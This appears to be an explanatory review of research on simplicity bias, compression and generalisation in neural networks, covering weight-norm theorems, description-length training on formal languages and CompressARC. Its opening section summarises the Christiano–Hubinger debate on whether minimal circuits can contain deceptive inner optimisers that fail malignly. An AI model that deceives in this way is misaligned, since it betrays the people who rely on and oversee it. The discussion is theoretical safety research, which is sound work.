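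In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be such an optimiser, which he calls a "daemon". He was fairly convinced that Solomonoff induction has this problem, because a short program can run an enormous amount of computation without being any longer. In a circuit, every step of reasoning takes gates. An optimiser that works out why it should predict well, and then predicts well, could be replaced by a smaller circuit that only predicts, so the smallest circuit should not contain that extra reasoning.

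Christiano saw two obstacles to a proof. First, nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. Second, the obvious proof requires a way to turn any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller circuit without one. If the daemon's reasoning is encrypted or thoroughly mixed up with the useful computation, no efficient procedure can separate them, even though a smaller circuit may exist. He did not think the question itself mattered much in practice, because realistic training methods also favour short descriptions, but he expected that answering it would help with more important questions.

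Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit can be harmful after all. He calls a circuit deceptive if it fails in a malign way on some input. His argument has two premises:

- For some varied set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score works by search. Given a task, it finds a suitable rule (a policy) and then follows that rule.
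- For at least one task in the set, this search finds a deceptive policy.

He then combines the tasks into a single task, in which one of the original tasks is chosen at random and the circuit has to solve it. A circuit's expected score on the combined task is its average score on the original tasks. The smallest circuit that reaches the required score on this single task is therefore the same as before, and it is deceptive on at least one input.

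Hubinger supports the first premise with tasks such as "classify this image, given these training examples". People solve such tasks with machine learning, and the smallest circuit might too. A table of solutions would be smaller for a few tasks, but it grows with each added task, while a learning procedure uses the same gates for all of them.

The second premise depends on the difference between a small search procedure and a search for small circuits. Finding the smallest policy takes more computation than a small circuit can do. The circuit will instead use whatever policy it can find with little computation, which Hubinger expects to be one with a short description. If short programs for hard tasks tend to be optimisers with unintended aims, as he and Christiano think likely, the inner search can return one. The pressure towards small circuits applies to the whole circuit, not to the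 policy it finds.

### Objections and Christiano's response

In the discussion below Hubinger's post, one reader found the first premise strange. The reader argued that if a preference for small circuits removes unnecessary reasoning about whether to predict well, it should also remove the search and keep only the result. A circuit could identify the task and then apply good rules of thumb for it. Hubinger replied that this becomes impossible when there are enough tasks. For example, it is hard to see what could find the minimum of any bowl-shaped function faster than a search that moves downhill step by step. The reader accepted that a lookup table would not work there, but still expected the best solution to consist of direct methods rather than a general-purpose search.

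Another reader observed that the proof does not use the search or the meaning of "deceptive". It shows that, for any property, if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has that property on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit with that property. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a set of one. The proof therefore shows only that two open questions are equivalent, and the conclusion depends entirely on the two premises. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than his use of it, and defended his account of search as the reason to believe the premises.

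The premises remain conjectures, and Hubinger warns that the claim about short programs does not carry over directly to real machine learning systems. Christiano's original intuition also has a weakness, which Hubinger later noted. An optimiser with a memory could work out once that it should predict well and look up that conclusion afterwards, avoiding much of the computation needed to repeat the reasoning.

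Christiano found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing, but thought penalising computation might still be useful. In the argument, the inner search causes the trouble, and the search for a small outer circuit may be harmless. He therefore asked whether a model could learn to penalise computation in its own searches. Suppose a model makes a long-range forecast by searching for a rule that fits past data, and a person has to judge the forecast before the outcome is known. The person can only judge how the model reached it. If penalising computation produces more trustworthy rules without making them less accurate, a well-informed judge will prefer forecasts from a search that includes the penalty. Training on these judgements would then push the model towards that safer kind of search. Christiano thought it quite unclear whether this would work, but plausible enough to keep considering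 such penalties.

Hubinger calls the underlying difficulty "forwarding the guarantee". A suitable measure of simplicity would have to favour searches that use the same measure. Program length is not guaranteed to meet this condition either, because the shortest search procedure may not look for the shortest rule.

The debate consists entirely of theoretical arguments. Neither Christiano nor Hubinger constructed a circuit containing a learned optimiser, and no computer can come close to finding the smallest circuit for tasks this varied. Researchers can, however, test the separate question of whether gradient descent favours small circuits.

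## Whether ordinary training selects short programs

Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples and can fit random labels. Yet when trained on correct labels, they usually predict well on new inputs, even without an explicit complexity penalty such as weight decay. The common explanation is that they are biased towards simple functions. Which of the earlier guarantees apply to ordinary networks depends on whether "simple" means a short program, a small circuit or something else.

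### Drawing weights at random

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the preference for simple functions in a case small enough to analyse in detail. A yes-or-no function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 answers describes it, and there are 2^128 such functions. The researchers took a network with ten layers of 40 units, drew its weights at random 100 million times, and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of drawing a function f this way, before any training, is its prior probability P(f). In place of Kolmogorov complexity, they used a measure K based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by referring back to earlier patterns in it.

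P(f) fell roughly as 2^(−K), as in the simplicity prior. The theory behind this gives only an upper limit on P(f), 2^(−aK+b), where a and b are constants, so some simple functions may also be rare.

About 2^K functions have complexity K, so the number of functions grows as fast as the probability of each one falls. The two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If the preference for simplicity were slightly weaker, with P(f) falling as 2^(−0.9K), all the functions with a complexity of 100 bits would together be 2^8 = 256 times as likely as all those with a complexity of 20 bits.

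Mingard and colleagues could weaken the preference because their networks used tanh, which squeezes each unit's output into the range from −1 to 1. When the random weights of such a network have a large spread, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and complex functions become more common. The researchers compared spreads of 1 and 8. They trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, starting from 1,000 random settings, and tested them on the other 64.

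For simple targets, the network with the weaker preference for simple functions made many more errors on the test inputs. It typically learned a function more complex than the target, while the other network most often learned one simpler than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

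Even under the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But this factor, about 2^83, is too small to offset the number of complex functions.

In another experiment, the researchers discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. The learner that picked at random did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error rose proportionally as they raised the limit, as expected from the Occam bound. Raising the limit hardly affected the network with a spread of 1, because its built-in bias towards simple functions had the same effect as the limit, even without information about the target's complexity.

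### What gradient descent adds

These probabilities describe untrained networks, and gradient descent might favour different functions. To test this, Mingard and colleagues tried to predict the complexity of trained networks from the prior alone. For each level of complexity, they took the five functions closest to the target, averaged their chances of fitting the training examples, and multiplied the result by the level's prior probability. The predictions agreed well with what gradient descent found, for both networks and several training set sizes.

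In their supplement, Mingard, Rees and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared gradient descent with random sampling for several types of network, on images and film reviews. Gradient descent found each function roughly as often as drawing random weights until they fit the data would. The preference for simple functions therefore seems to come mostly from the architecture. Mingard, Rees and colleagues also prove that tanh networks with a large enough spread of random weights give every function the same prior probability in the limit of infinitely many layers.

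A trained network is then more like a random draw from the weighted vote than like the shortest program that fits the data. Training from different random starts produced many different functions that all fit the training data.

Larger tasks gave similar results. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs made more errors on new images when they had a larger spread or more layers. When the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the digits' labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the difference between the networks shrank. This evidence is less direct, because nobody can calculate the probabilities of individual functions for tasks of this size.

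The experiments do not establish that networks prefer short programs in particular. On inputs of a few bits, the compression measure correlates with both the number of logical operations a function needs and its sensitivity, which is how often changing one input bit changes the answer. These measures differ for parity, which has a very short program but the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any bit always changes the answer. Networks with random weights mostly compute functions that are less sensitive than average, so parity should be rarer than its eight-character program suggests. The test inputs also came from the same set of 128 as the training inputs, so the results concern only in-domain generalisation.

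### Searching a network of fixed size

An obvious objection to describing ordinary training as a search for short programs is that every candidate has the same number of weights. A learner that looks for the shortest program compares candidates of different lengths, but gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose size is fixed before training.

But candidates of equal size can contain programs of unequal length. Suppose a machine reads 100-bit strings and ignores everything after the program's final instruction. A 10-bit program can then have any of 2^90 endings, so a random 100-bit string begins with it with probability 2^90/2^100 = 2^(−10). A 20-bit program has probability 2^(−20). The simplicity prior assigns these same probabilities, although here all the strings are equally long. In a network, the weights that do not affect the output correspond to the ignored bits. A function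 that needs few precisely set weights leaves the others free, so more of the possible settings compute it.

Trained networks contain many weights they don't need. Mingard and colleagues cite work in which researchers pruned more than 90% of a network's weights without making it less accurate. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, pruning 90% would shorten the description from 16 billion bits to about 2.1 billion, with 1.6 billion for the remaining weights' values and 0.5 billion for their positions.

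That is still an extremely long program, and the Occam bound for exact fits would give no information about it with fewer than about 1.4 billion independent examples. Neighbouring words in a language model's training data are not independent, so each word could not be counted as a separate example. Pruning shows that the effective program can be much smaller than the network, but not that it is close to the shortest program that fits the data.

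An ordinary network's fixed size limits its running time, so circuit size is the natural measure of its simplicity. A network that applies the same layers repeatedly has no such limit. Two recent theorems relate the size of the weights to simplicity, one for each kind of network.

### The smallest weights and the shortest program

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers a transformer that applies a single block of layers repeatedly. After each pass it adds one position to its sequence, which gives it as much memory as it needs. Every weight is a whole-number multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K, take all such networks that compute f and find the smallest possible sum of squared weights. As K grows, the ratio between

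(smallest sum of squared weights) / δ²

and

K / log₂ K

approaches 1. The result holds for other powers of the weights as well as squares.

Rescaling made weight norm a poor measure of program length in ordinary networks. The fixed step prevents this rescaling because every nonzero weight adds at least δ² to the sum.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. If the sum of squares is N × δ², at most N weights can be nonzero. Musat removes the units that no longer receive any signal, then lists the remaining weights with their positions. Each position takes about log₂ N bits, so the list takes about N × log₂ N bits, plus a smaller amount for the values. Adding a fixed program that simulates the network gives a program for f. Therefore, no network with small weights can compute a function that lacks a short program.

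The other half turns a program into a network, and has to do so very economically:

1. Take a square table of weights in which every entry is either 0 or δ. The program is stored in the choice of which entries are nonzero. Since there are many possible positions, each nonzero weight can store several bits.
2. Add two counters, one for the row and one for the column, which move through the table and read one entry at a time.
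3. Add a network of fixed size that decodes the entries and runs the resulting program on the input, as a universal computer would.

The last two parts become negligible as the program gets longer, but the formula is accurate only for enormous programs. To store a million bits, Musat's construction uses a table with about 2,500 rows and 375,000 nonzero weights, while K/log₂ K is about 50,000. Even for a trillion bits, the construction needs more than twice as many weights as the formula gives.

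The first half of the proof also gives a generalisation bound that depends on the weights and not on the size of the network. If 10,000 weights equal δ and the rest are zero, listing them takes about 133,000 bits, apart from a term whose constant Musat does not specify. Without that term, the Occam bound would become informative at about 92,000 examples, whether the network had a million weights or a billion.

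### The smallest weights and the smallest circuit

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks (ResNets), which have no loops and in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. The paper measures simplicity by the size of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Since the network's outputs are real numbers, Jacot considers how many gates a circuit needs to approximate a function with an error of at most ε. If this number grows as ε^(−γ), halving ε multiplies it by 2^γ.

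He calls functions with γ greater than 2 "harder than Monte Carlo", because estimating an average by random sampling takes a number of samples proportional to ε^(−2). He infers a γ of about 18 from the measured performance of large language models, which would mean that halving the error takes some 260,000 times as many gates.

When γ is above 2, we can average many functions with a circuit that is only a constant factor larger than an accurate circuit for one of them. Suppose we want the average of a thousand functions. We can sample some of them at random rather than build an accurate circuit for each. We average many crude circuits, then add corrections from a smaller number of better circuits, then from a still smaller number of very accurate ones. Accurate circuits are so much larger than crude ones in this range that the few most accurate account for most of the total size.

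This makes Jacot's measure of complexity convex up to a constant factor, meaning that the complexity of a mixture is at most that constant times the average complexity of its parts. Problems with a convex objective are often easy to solve by small steps, because the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Searching for small circuits gate by gate doesn't have this advantage.

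To connect circuits with weights, Jacot multiplies the absolute value of each weight by how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in it, then adds up the products to get a total, R. He then removes connections at random and enlarges those that remain, so that the output stays the same on average. A rough calculation shows that about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error below ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, regardless of how many the original network had. The rigorous proof needs a more complicated version of R.

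In the other direction, he builds a ResNet from a series of increasingly accurate circuits. Both translations are inefficient, and going from a circuit to a ResNet and back can square the number of gates. So if a thousand gates are enough, minimising R guarantees only a circuit of about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The increase is much smaller for functions built from a series of smooth steps.

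Jacot's measure also requires functions to be smooth, which has nothing to do with circuit size. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold takes only a few gates to compute, but its complexity as a ResNet is infinite because a continuous network cannot reproduce the jump exactly.

### From the minimum to what training finds

Both theorems describe globally optimal weights. Musat states that his results cover only these optima and not the course of training, and Jacot lists proving that gradient descent converges as a future goal. Weight decay also differs from Jacot's R because it penalises all weights alike, whatever their effect on the output. Jacot suggests that training ResNets amounts to a greedy search for small circuits, but he does not prove this.

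Cryptography gives a general reason to doubt that gradient descent always gets near the minimum size. The conjectures that rule out an efficient search for small circuits also rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size. If they are true, any proof that gradient descent succeeds must exclude some data, or allow networks or training times that are too large in practice. The grokking experiments are a milder example. Networks trained with weight decay kept a memorised solution for a long time although one with smaller weights was available.

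Musat proves that if training did reach the minimum of the loss plus a suitable penalty λ on the weights, it would compress the data almost as well as the best two-part code, with the ratio of the two lengths approaching 1. The right λ is proportional to the logarithm of the total code length, so a rough estimate of that length is enough to set λ. For a code of about a million bits, an estimate ten times too large raises λ by only about a sixth.

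However, a ratio close to 1 can still mean a large difference in bits. If the best code is a million bits long and the minimum-norm network's code is 1% longer, the difference is 10,000 bits. A shortcut and the intended rule may differ in length by much less, so we cannot use the theorem to predict which of them the minimum-norm network would follow.

Musat also asks whether random weights in looped networks give something like the simplicity prior, as they do in Mingard and colleagues' small networks. His preliminary answer is no. He draws the weights independently in wider and wider networks. If the expected number of nonzero weights keeps growing, networks with small weights almost never occur. If that number stays finite, almost every network runs without producing any output. He leaves open whether another way of drawing the weights or the network's dimensions would work. For now, the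 smallest-weights and random-weights arguments are separate explanations, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

### Simple without being short

Even a Bayesian learner need not favour the shorter of two programs that fit equally well. This follows from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights give the same predictions. The theory measures a solution's complexity by its learning coefficient, λ (unrelated to the penalty λ above). After n examples, the combined Bayesian weight of the settings close to the solution shrinks roughly as n^(−λ). In a regular statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network a parameter can add less than 1/2, because λ depends on how quickly the predictions get worse away from the solution.

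A computer with unreliable reading shows how this differs from program length. Suppose that a universal machine reads a program's code repeatedly while it runs, and that each symbol has a small probability of being misread. The learner's candidates are programs together with these probabilities. For an ordinary symbol, a small probability of misreading leads to wrong outputs, and the symbol adds up to 1/2 to λ. If the program still gives the right output after any s misreadings of a symbol, that symbol adds at most

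1/(s+2).

So a symbol that tolerates one misreading adds at most 1/3. If the contributions add up, a 1,000-symbol program without this protection has a λ of 500, while a 1,400-symbol program in which every symbol tolerates one misreading has a λ of at most 467. With enough data, the learner would favour the longer program.

A program can get this kind of protection by running the same calculation several times and taking a majority vote, which adds little code but a lot of running time. Simplicity in this sense includes robustness, so the simplest program may not be the shortest or the fastest. The result concerns Bayesian learning on an artificial machine. Nobody has shown that gradient descent makes neural networks more likely to learn programs that correct their own errors, and the relation between gradient descent and Bayesian learning is only partly understood.

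### Tasks that the usual preference does not suit

If the preference comes from the architecture, changing the architecture should change which functions a network finds. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing only the activation function, the function each unit applies to its weighted sum. They replaced the usual rectified linear unit (ReLU) with a curve made of about 50 straight pieces, whose shape was learned from the data.

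The method has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a network from random weights with the curve held fixed. The outer loop adjusts the curve to reduce the network's error on examples kept out of training. The process then repeats with new random weights and a new split of the data, which selects a curve that helps new networks generalise. To measure a trained network's complexity, the researchers moved in a straight line from one training input to another and added up how much the output rose and fell along the way.

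For image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than the ReLU. When the search started from the ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoothed version almost identical to one already in common use. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers had already found a nearly optimal function by trial and error, since image tasks guided much of deep learning's development.

The result changed when the networks had to output the class of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a 7, instead of choosing among ten categories. Learned curves now gave clearly better accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

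Tabular data was difficult for the networks for a different reason. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, whereas networks with ReLUs tend to produce gradual changes. Functions with these abrupt changes have small circuits but do not suit Jacot's ResNets. On 16 data sets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data by a series of thresholds. Networks that used learned curves instead of ReLUs performed as well as the trees, and those with a separate learned curve for each column sometimes beat them. The best level of complexity varied between data sets. On some, a simple function was best and the ReLU did quite well.

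On pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, much like those of Shah and colleagues, networks with ReLUs again relied on the digit. One learned curve made the networks rely more on the photograph, and another made them rely more on the digit. To find these curves, the researchers needed validation images in which only one of the two parts predicted the label, so they had to know about the shortcut in advance. The effect also partly faded with enough training, as the networks came to rely mainly on the simpler feature again.

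The largest gains came on the kind of arithmetic task used to study grokking. For addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than those with ReLUs, and the long delay before generalisation almost disappeared. A single activation function learned for 22 such tasks gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for the ReLU. Some of these networks lost accuracy as training continued, which the researchers could not explain.

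Teney and colleagues describe the learned curves as favouring more complex functions, but their measure of complexity differs from program length. The curve they found for modular addition looks like a sine wave, which counts as complex on their measure because it rises and falls many times. A program for a sine wave is nevertheless very short. A network of ReLUs has to build each wave from many straight pieces, while a network with the learned curve can produce one with a single unit. Changing the activation function is like adding a command to a programming language, and it makes a rule that was already short in Python short for the network too.

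Teney and colleagues used small, fully connected networks in their experiments, and they had to learn the curves from data for each kind of task. They say that predicting, before training, whether an architecture suits a data set is an open problem.

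## What happens when networks are trained to minimise description length

Ordinary training favours simple functions only indirectly. Training a network to minimise the length of the two-part code tests compression more directly. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, already measures the bits needed to encode the data given the network, so the remaining step is to encode the network itself as a string of bits.

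### Writing a network in bits

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, encode each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by the numerator and denominator. The code for each whole number has as many 1s as the number has binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves, which makes it prefix-free. The number 2 is 10 in binary, so its code is 11010, and the code for 5 is 1110101. The weight 2/5 therefore takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

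If training can change a network's architecture, the description has to include the architecture too. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) adds the number of units, each unit's type, activation function and bias, and the connections between units.

The usual penalties on weights measure only their size. The L2 penalty is weight decay with strength λ, and the L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. These can rank weights very differently from the bit count:

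| Weight | Bits | Absolute value (L1) | Square (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 19 | 127 | 16,129 |
| 1/10 | 13 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,117/50,000 | 57 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |

Penalising large weights does not limit description length, because a small weight can hold any amount of information. Abudy (2025), in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, imagines storing the whole of *War and Peace* in the digits after the decimal point of a single weight below 1. Computers store weights with limited precision, but a large network could spread the text over many of them. A book of three million characters, at eight bits each, would fit into 1.5 million 16-bit weights. Lan and colleagues think gradient descent would probably not find such weights, though a better search might. Musat's theorem about small weights rules them out by requiring every weight to be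 a multiple of a fixed step.

### A network that counts exactly

Lan and colleagues used the language 0^n1^n, written as a^n b^n, and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a string one symbol at a time, keep a few numbers in memory, and output probabilities for the next symbol. The number of a's in a string is unpredictable, but once the first b appears, the symbols so far determine all the rest, including the marker that ends the string. Accuracy here means the share of these predictable symbols that the network gets right.

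They first built an LSTM by hand that is correct for every n. Its memory holds three numbers, one of which goes up by 1 for every a and down by 1 for every b, and the network predicts the end of the string when this count returns to zero. The LSTM controls its memory through gates, whose values come very close to 0 or 1 only when their inputs are large, so it needs large weights, such as 127, to keep the count from drifting.

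LSTMs the same size as the hand-built network were then trained by gradient descent with 3,360 combinations of settings, which varied the amount of data, the penalty on the weights, and other precautions against overfitting, such as early stopping. The network with the lowest loss on validation strings had trained on 950 strings, the longest with n = 21. On test strings with n from 1 to 1,500, its accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 100% for the hand-built network. It handled every string up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. Its memory contained an inaccurate counter. The validation strings went up to n = 71, so selecting by validation loss may have favoured a network that worked up to about that point.

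To see which objectives would lead to the exact network, Lan and colleagues scored both networks and others around them. They changed all the weights along two random directions and scored a grid of 2,601 points.

| Objective | Lowest score near the hand-built network | Lowest score near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 (λ = 0.1) | 250 | 16.7 |
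| Cross-entropy + L2 (λ = 0.1) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Cross-entropy + description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Cross-entropy is nearly the same for the two networks, and the L1 and L2 penalties strongly favour the one that miscounts. Only description length favours the exact one. Description length was also the only objective for which the hand-built network scored lowest among nearby networks. With L2, the lowest-scoring network nearby was 99.87% accurate. With L1, the accuracy of the lowest-scoring network nearby ranged from 100% for the weakest penalty to zero for the strongest.

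The neighbourhood test is easy to pass when the objective is description length. A small random step might change a weight from 127, which takes 19 bits to encode, to 130.37, which takes 45. Almost any network with simple weights would therefore have the lowest score in its neighbourhood, even if its answers were wrong.

The scores also combine the full length of the network with the average number of bits per symbol, so the data have almost no influence. By this formula, a network whose weights are all zero would beat the exact one, although it gives every symbol the same probability. It is better to count the bits for all 950 training strings. The total, including the network, is then about 6,700 bits for the exact network and at least 8,500 for the network of zeros. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their exploration is not exhaustive and that a worse network with a better score might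 exist.

### Searching from an exact network

Abudy and colleagues tested the objectives more thoroughly by starting a search with an exact network and checking whether it survived. A good objective should give it up only for one that is at least as good. They used six artificial languages:

- a^nb^n, and a^nb^nc^n, which adds the same number of c's
- Dyck-1, correctly nested brackets of one kind, and Dyck-2, with two kinds
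- nested sums such as ((1+1)+1)
- a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

The description length of a network changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with 500 networks, one exact and the others random. At each step it picks two at random and replaces the worse one with a mutated copy of the better. A mutation can add or remove units and connections, or change a weight or an activation function.

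They trained a network on 500 strings and measured how many more bits it needed to encode test strings than the true probabilities would require. When they used no penalty, they limited the network's length to three times that of the exact network.

| Language | Exact network, bits | Network found with description length, bits | Excess with description length | Excess with L1 | Excess with L2 | Excess with no penalty |
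|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^nb^n | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| a^nb^nc^n | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| English fragment | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

Minimising description length gave the best result for every language. With the other objectives, the search moved from the exact network to longer ones that fitted chance features of the training strings. For Dyck-2 without a penalty, encoding the training strings with the final network took 6.1% fewer bits than with the true probabilities, but encoding the test strings took 12.5% more.

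When the search could change only weights and biases, all the objectives did about equally well on a^nb^n and a^nb^nc^n, but they still differed on the harder languages. For the English fragment, the excess was 0.8% with description length, 12.7% with L1 and 39.3% with L2.

Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from exact networks for three of the languages, without the description-length objective. Test results got only slightly worse without a penalty. The decline was larger with a penalty, and for Dyck-1 the excess rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. This supports the claim that standard penalties move a network away from a correct solution, though often only slightly.

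The genetic search may exaggerate the advantage of description length over L1 and L2. In the exact network for a^nb^n, the absolute values of the weights add up to 7 and their squares to 15, while encoding the training strings takes 1,532 bits. Unless λ is large, these penalties are too weak to prevent overfitting, and the only value Abudy and colleagues report is 1. Some of the exact networks, including the one for Dyck-1, also came from earlier searches that had minimised description length, so it is less surprising that the search kept them when it used the same objective.

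Minimising description length did not always preserve exactness either. For Dyck-2, it replaced the exact network with a shorter one that needed 2% more bits on the test strings. For the English fragment, it chose a network that assigned zero probability to a word that occurs in a correct sentence. In both cases, there was too little data for minimising description length to favour an exact network. With a fixed architecture, the search found an exact Dyck-2 network of 490 bits, 163 more than the inexact one. The exact network saves about 0.05 bits per test string, so it would give the shorter total after roughly 3,500 strings, but the learner had only 500.

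The percentages also barely measure performance on long strings. The test weights every string by its probability, and for a^nb^n, strings with n above 20 have a combined probability of 0.08%. The a^nb^n network found with L1 gave zero probability to a symbol in at least one correct string, yet its excess was only 0.2%. For the bracket languages, test strings had at most 10 symbols, while training strings could have up to 200. The best evidence on longer strings comes from a 2022 study that Lan and colleagues describe. In it, a genetic search that minimised description length found networks for a^nb^n and Dyck-1 that are correct for strings of any length.

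### Why gradient descent misses the short network

Genetic search takes a lot of computation. Each run by Abudy and colleagues used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, although the exact networks had only 7 to 28 units. Their gradient descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. A smooth version of description length would make gradient descent possible.

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) constructed a description-length objective for transformers. Each weight has a probability distribution over values instead of an exact value, and a weight that does not need to be precise takes few bits. Weights also take fewer bits if they cluster around a few shared values. Shaw and colleagues prove that, as the transformer's size and running time increase, the minimum of this kind of objective is at most a constant number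 of bits above the length of the best two-part code.

Researchers tested the description-length objective on parity, using test strings longer than those in training. They also set a transformer's weights by hand to compute parity and used those weights as a second starting point for training.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cross-entropy alone | not measured | 56.4% |
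| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks fitted the training data perfectly. The objective favours the correct network by a factor of more than 3,000, but gradient descent did not find it from random weights, so the obstacle in these experiments was the search. Shaw and colleagues found a possible cause in a smaller network that only had to copy its input. The shared distribution of weights had collapsed into a single peak, whereas the short solution needs several narrow ones.

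### Compressing one puzzle at a time

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) applied compression to a harder set of problems, the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the same rule to a new grid and has two guesses to get every cell right.

Their system, CompressARC, looks for a short program that prints all the known grids, with anything at all in place of the missing one. If the program is short because it expresses the rule, the grid it prints there should be the answer. The program works as follows:

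1. It generates a set of random numbers, z, from a stored seed.
2. A neural network turns z into probabilities for the colour of every cell.
3. The program draws the colours at random, using a second stored seed that makes all the known cells come out right.

The seed for z gets longer the more z has to differ from ordinary noise, and the seed for the colours gets longer the less probable the network makes the known grids. Finding the actual seeds would take exponential time, but their lengths are easy to estimate, and gradient descent can minimise the estimates. CompressARC starts each puzzle with random weights and trains only on that puzzle. Its network has 76,000 weights and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

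CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles. A standard image network, also trained only on the puzzle it was solving, solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. The benchmark organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls CompressARC's generalisation remarkable for such a small network, and the organisers gave it third place in their paper awards. Systems trained on more data have scored much higher. Liao and Gu cite 40.3% for a network trained only on ARC-AGI puzzles. For OpenAI's o3, which was trained on data from the whole internet, they cite a 2024 score of 87.5% on a separate evaluation set of the same difficulty.

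In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. Liao and Gu examined z after training and found that 14 of its 18 parts no longer held any information. The other four contained the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule. In some training runs, one of these four parts also lost its information, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the answer.

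CompressARC leaves the network's weights out of the description length it minimises. The weights would take about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each, while a puzzle with eight ten-by-ten grids takes only about 2,700 bits to write out, so the weights could in principle store the puzzle without adding to the length being minimised. Liao and Gu call the omission "somewhat reckless" and think including the weights might improve the results. They note that under certain conditions this would amount to adding an L2 penalty, the kind that did badly on the formal languages.

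The comparison with the standard image network does not show how much compression contributes, because CompressARC also has an architecture designed for these puzzles. By default, the architecture treats two puzzles as equally likely if they differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a swap of colours. Breaking these symmetries takes extra bits in z.

### Rules that are short in the chosen encoding

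CompressARC can fill in missing areas, crop a grid and connect dots with lines, but it cannot count, rotate shapes or repeat an operation many times. Liao and Gu believe its abilities come from particular layers that they designed for the purpose. They used the training puzzles to develop these layers, so the evaluation puzzles are the fairer test. They also cite a program with no neural network that scored 40% on a different evaluation set by searching combinations of hand-written operations. A good choice of operations can evidently solve many of these puzzles without any learning.

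Abudy and colleagues also used an encoding in which the intended rule is short. Their exact networks take between 113 and 967 bits, always fewer than the 500 training strings take. For each language, the search could use the activation functions that the exact network needed. For Dyck-2, these included rounding down and taking the remainder after division by 3, which let a network track all the open brackets in a single number. Without these functions, the same rule would probably take many more bits to encode, and the learner would need more strings before adopting it reduced the total description length.

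These conditions favour compression. With other training data, the same objective could select a shortcut, for instance if the training strings were so short that encoding a list of them took fewer bits than encoding a rule for counting.
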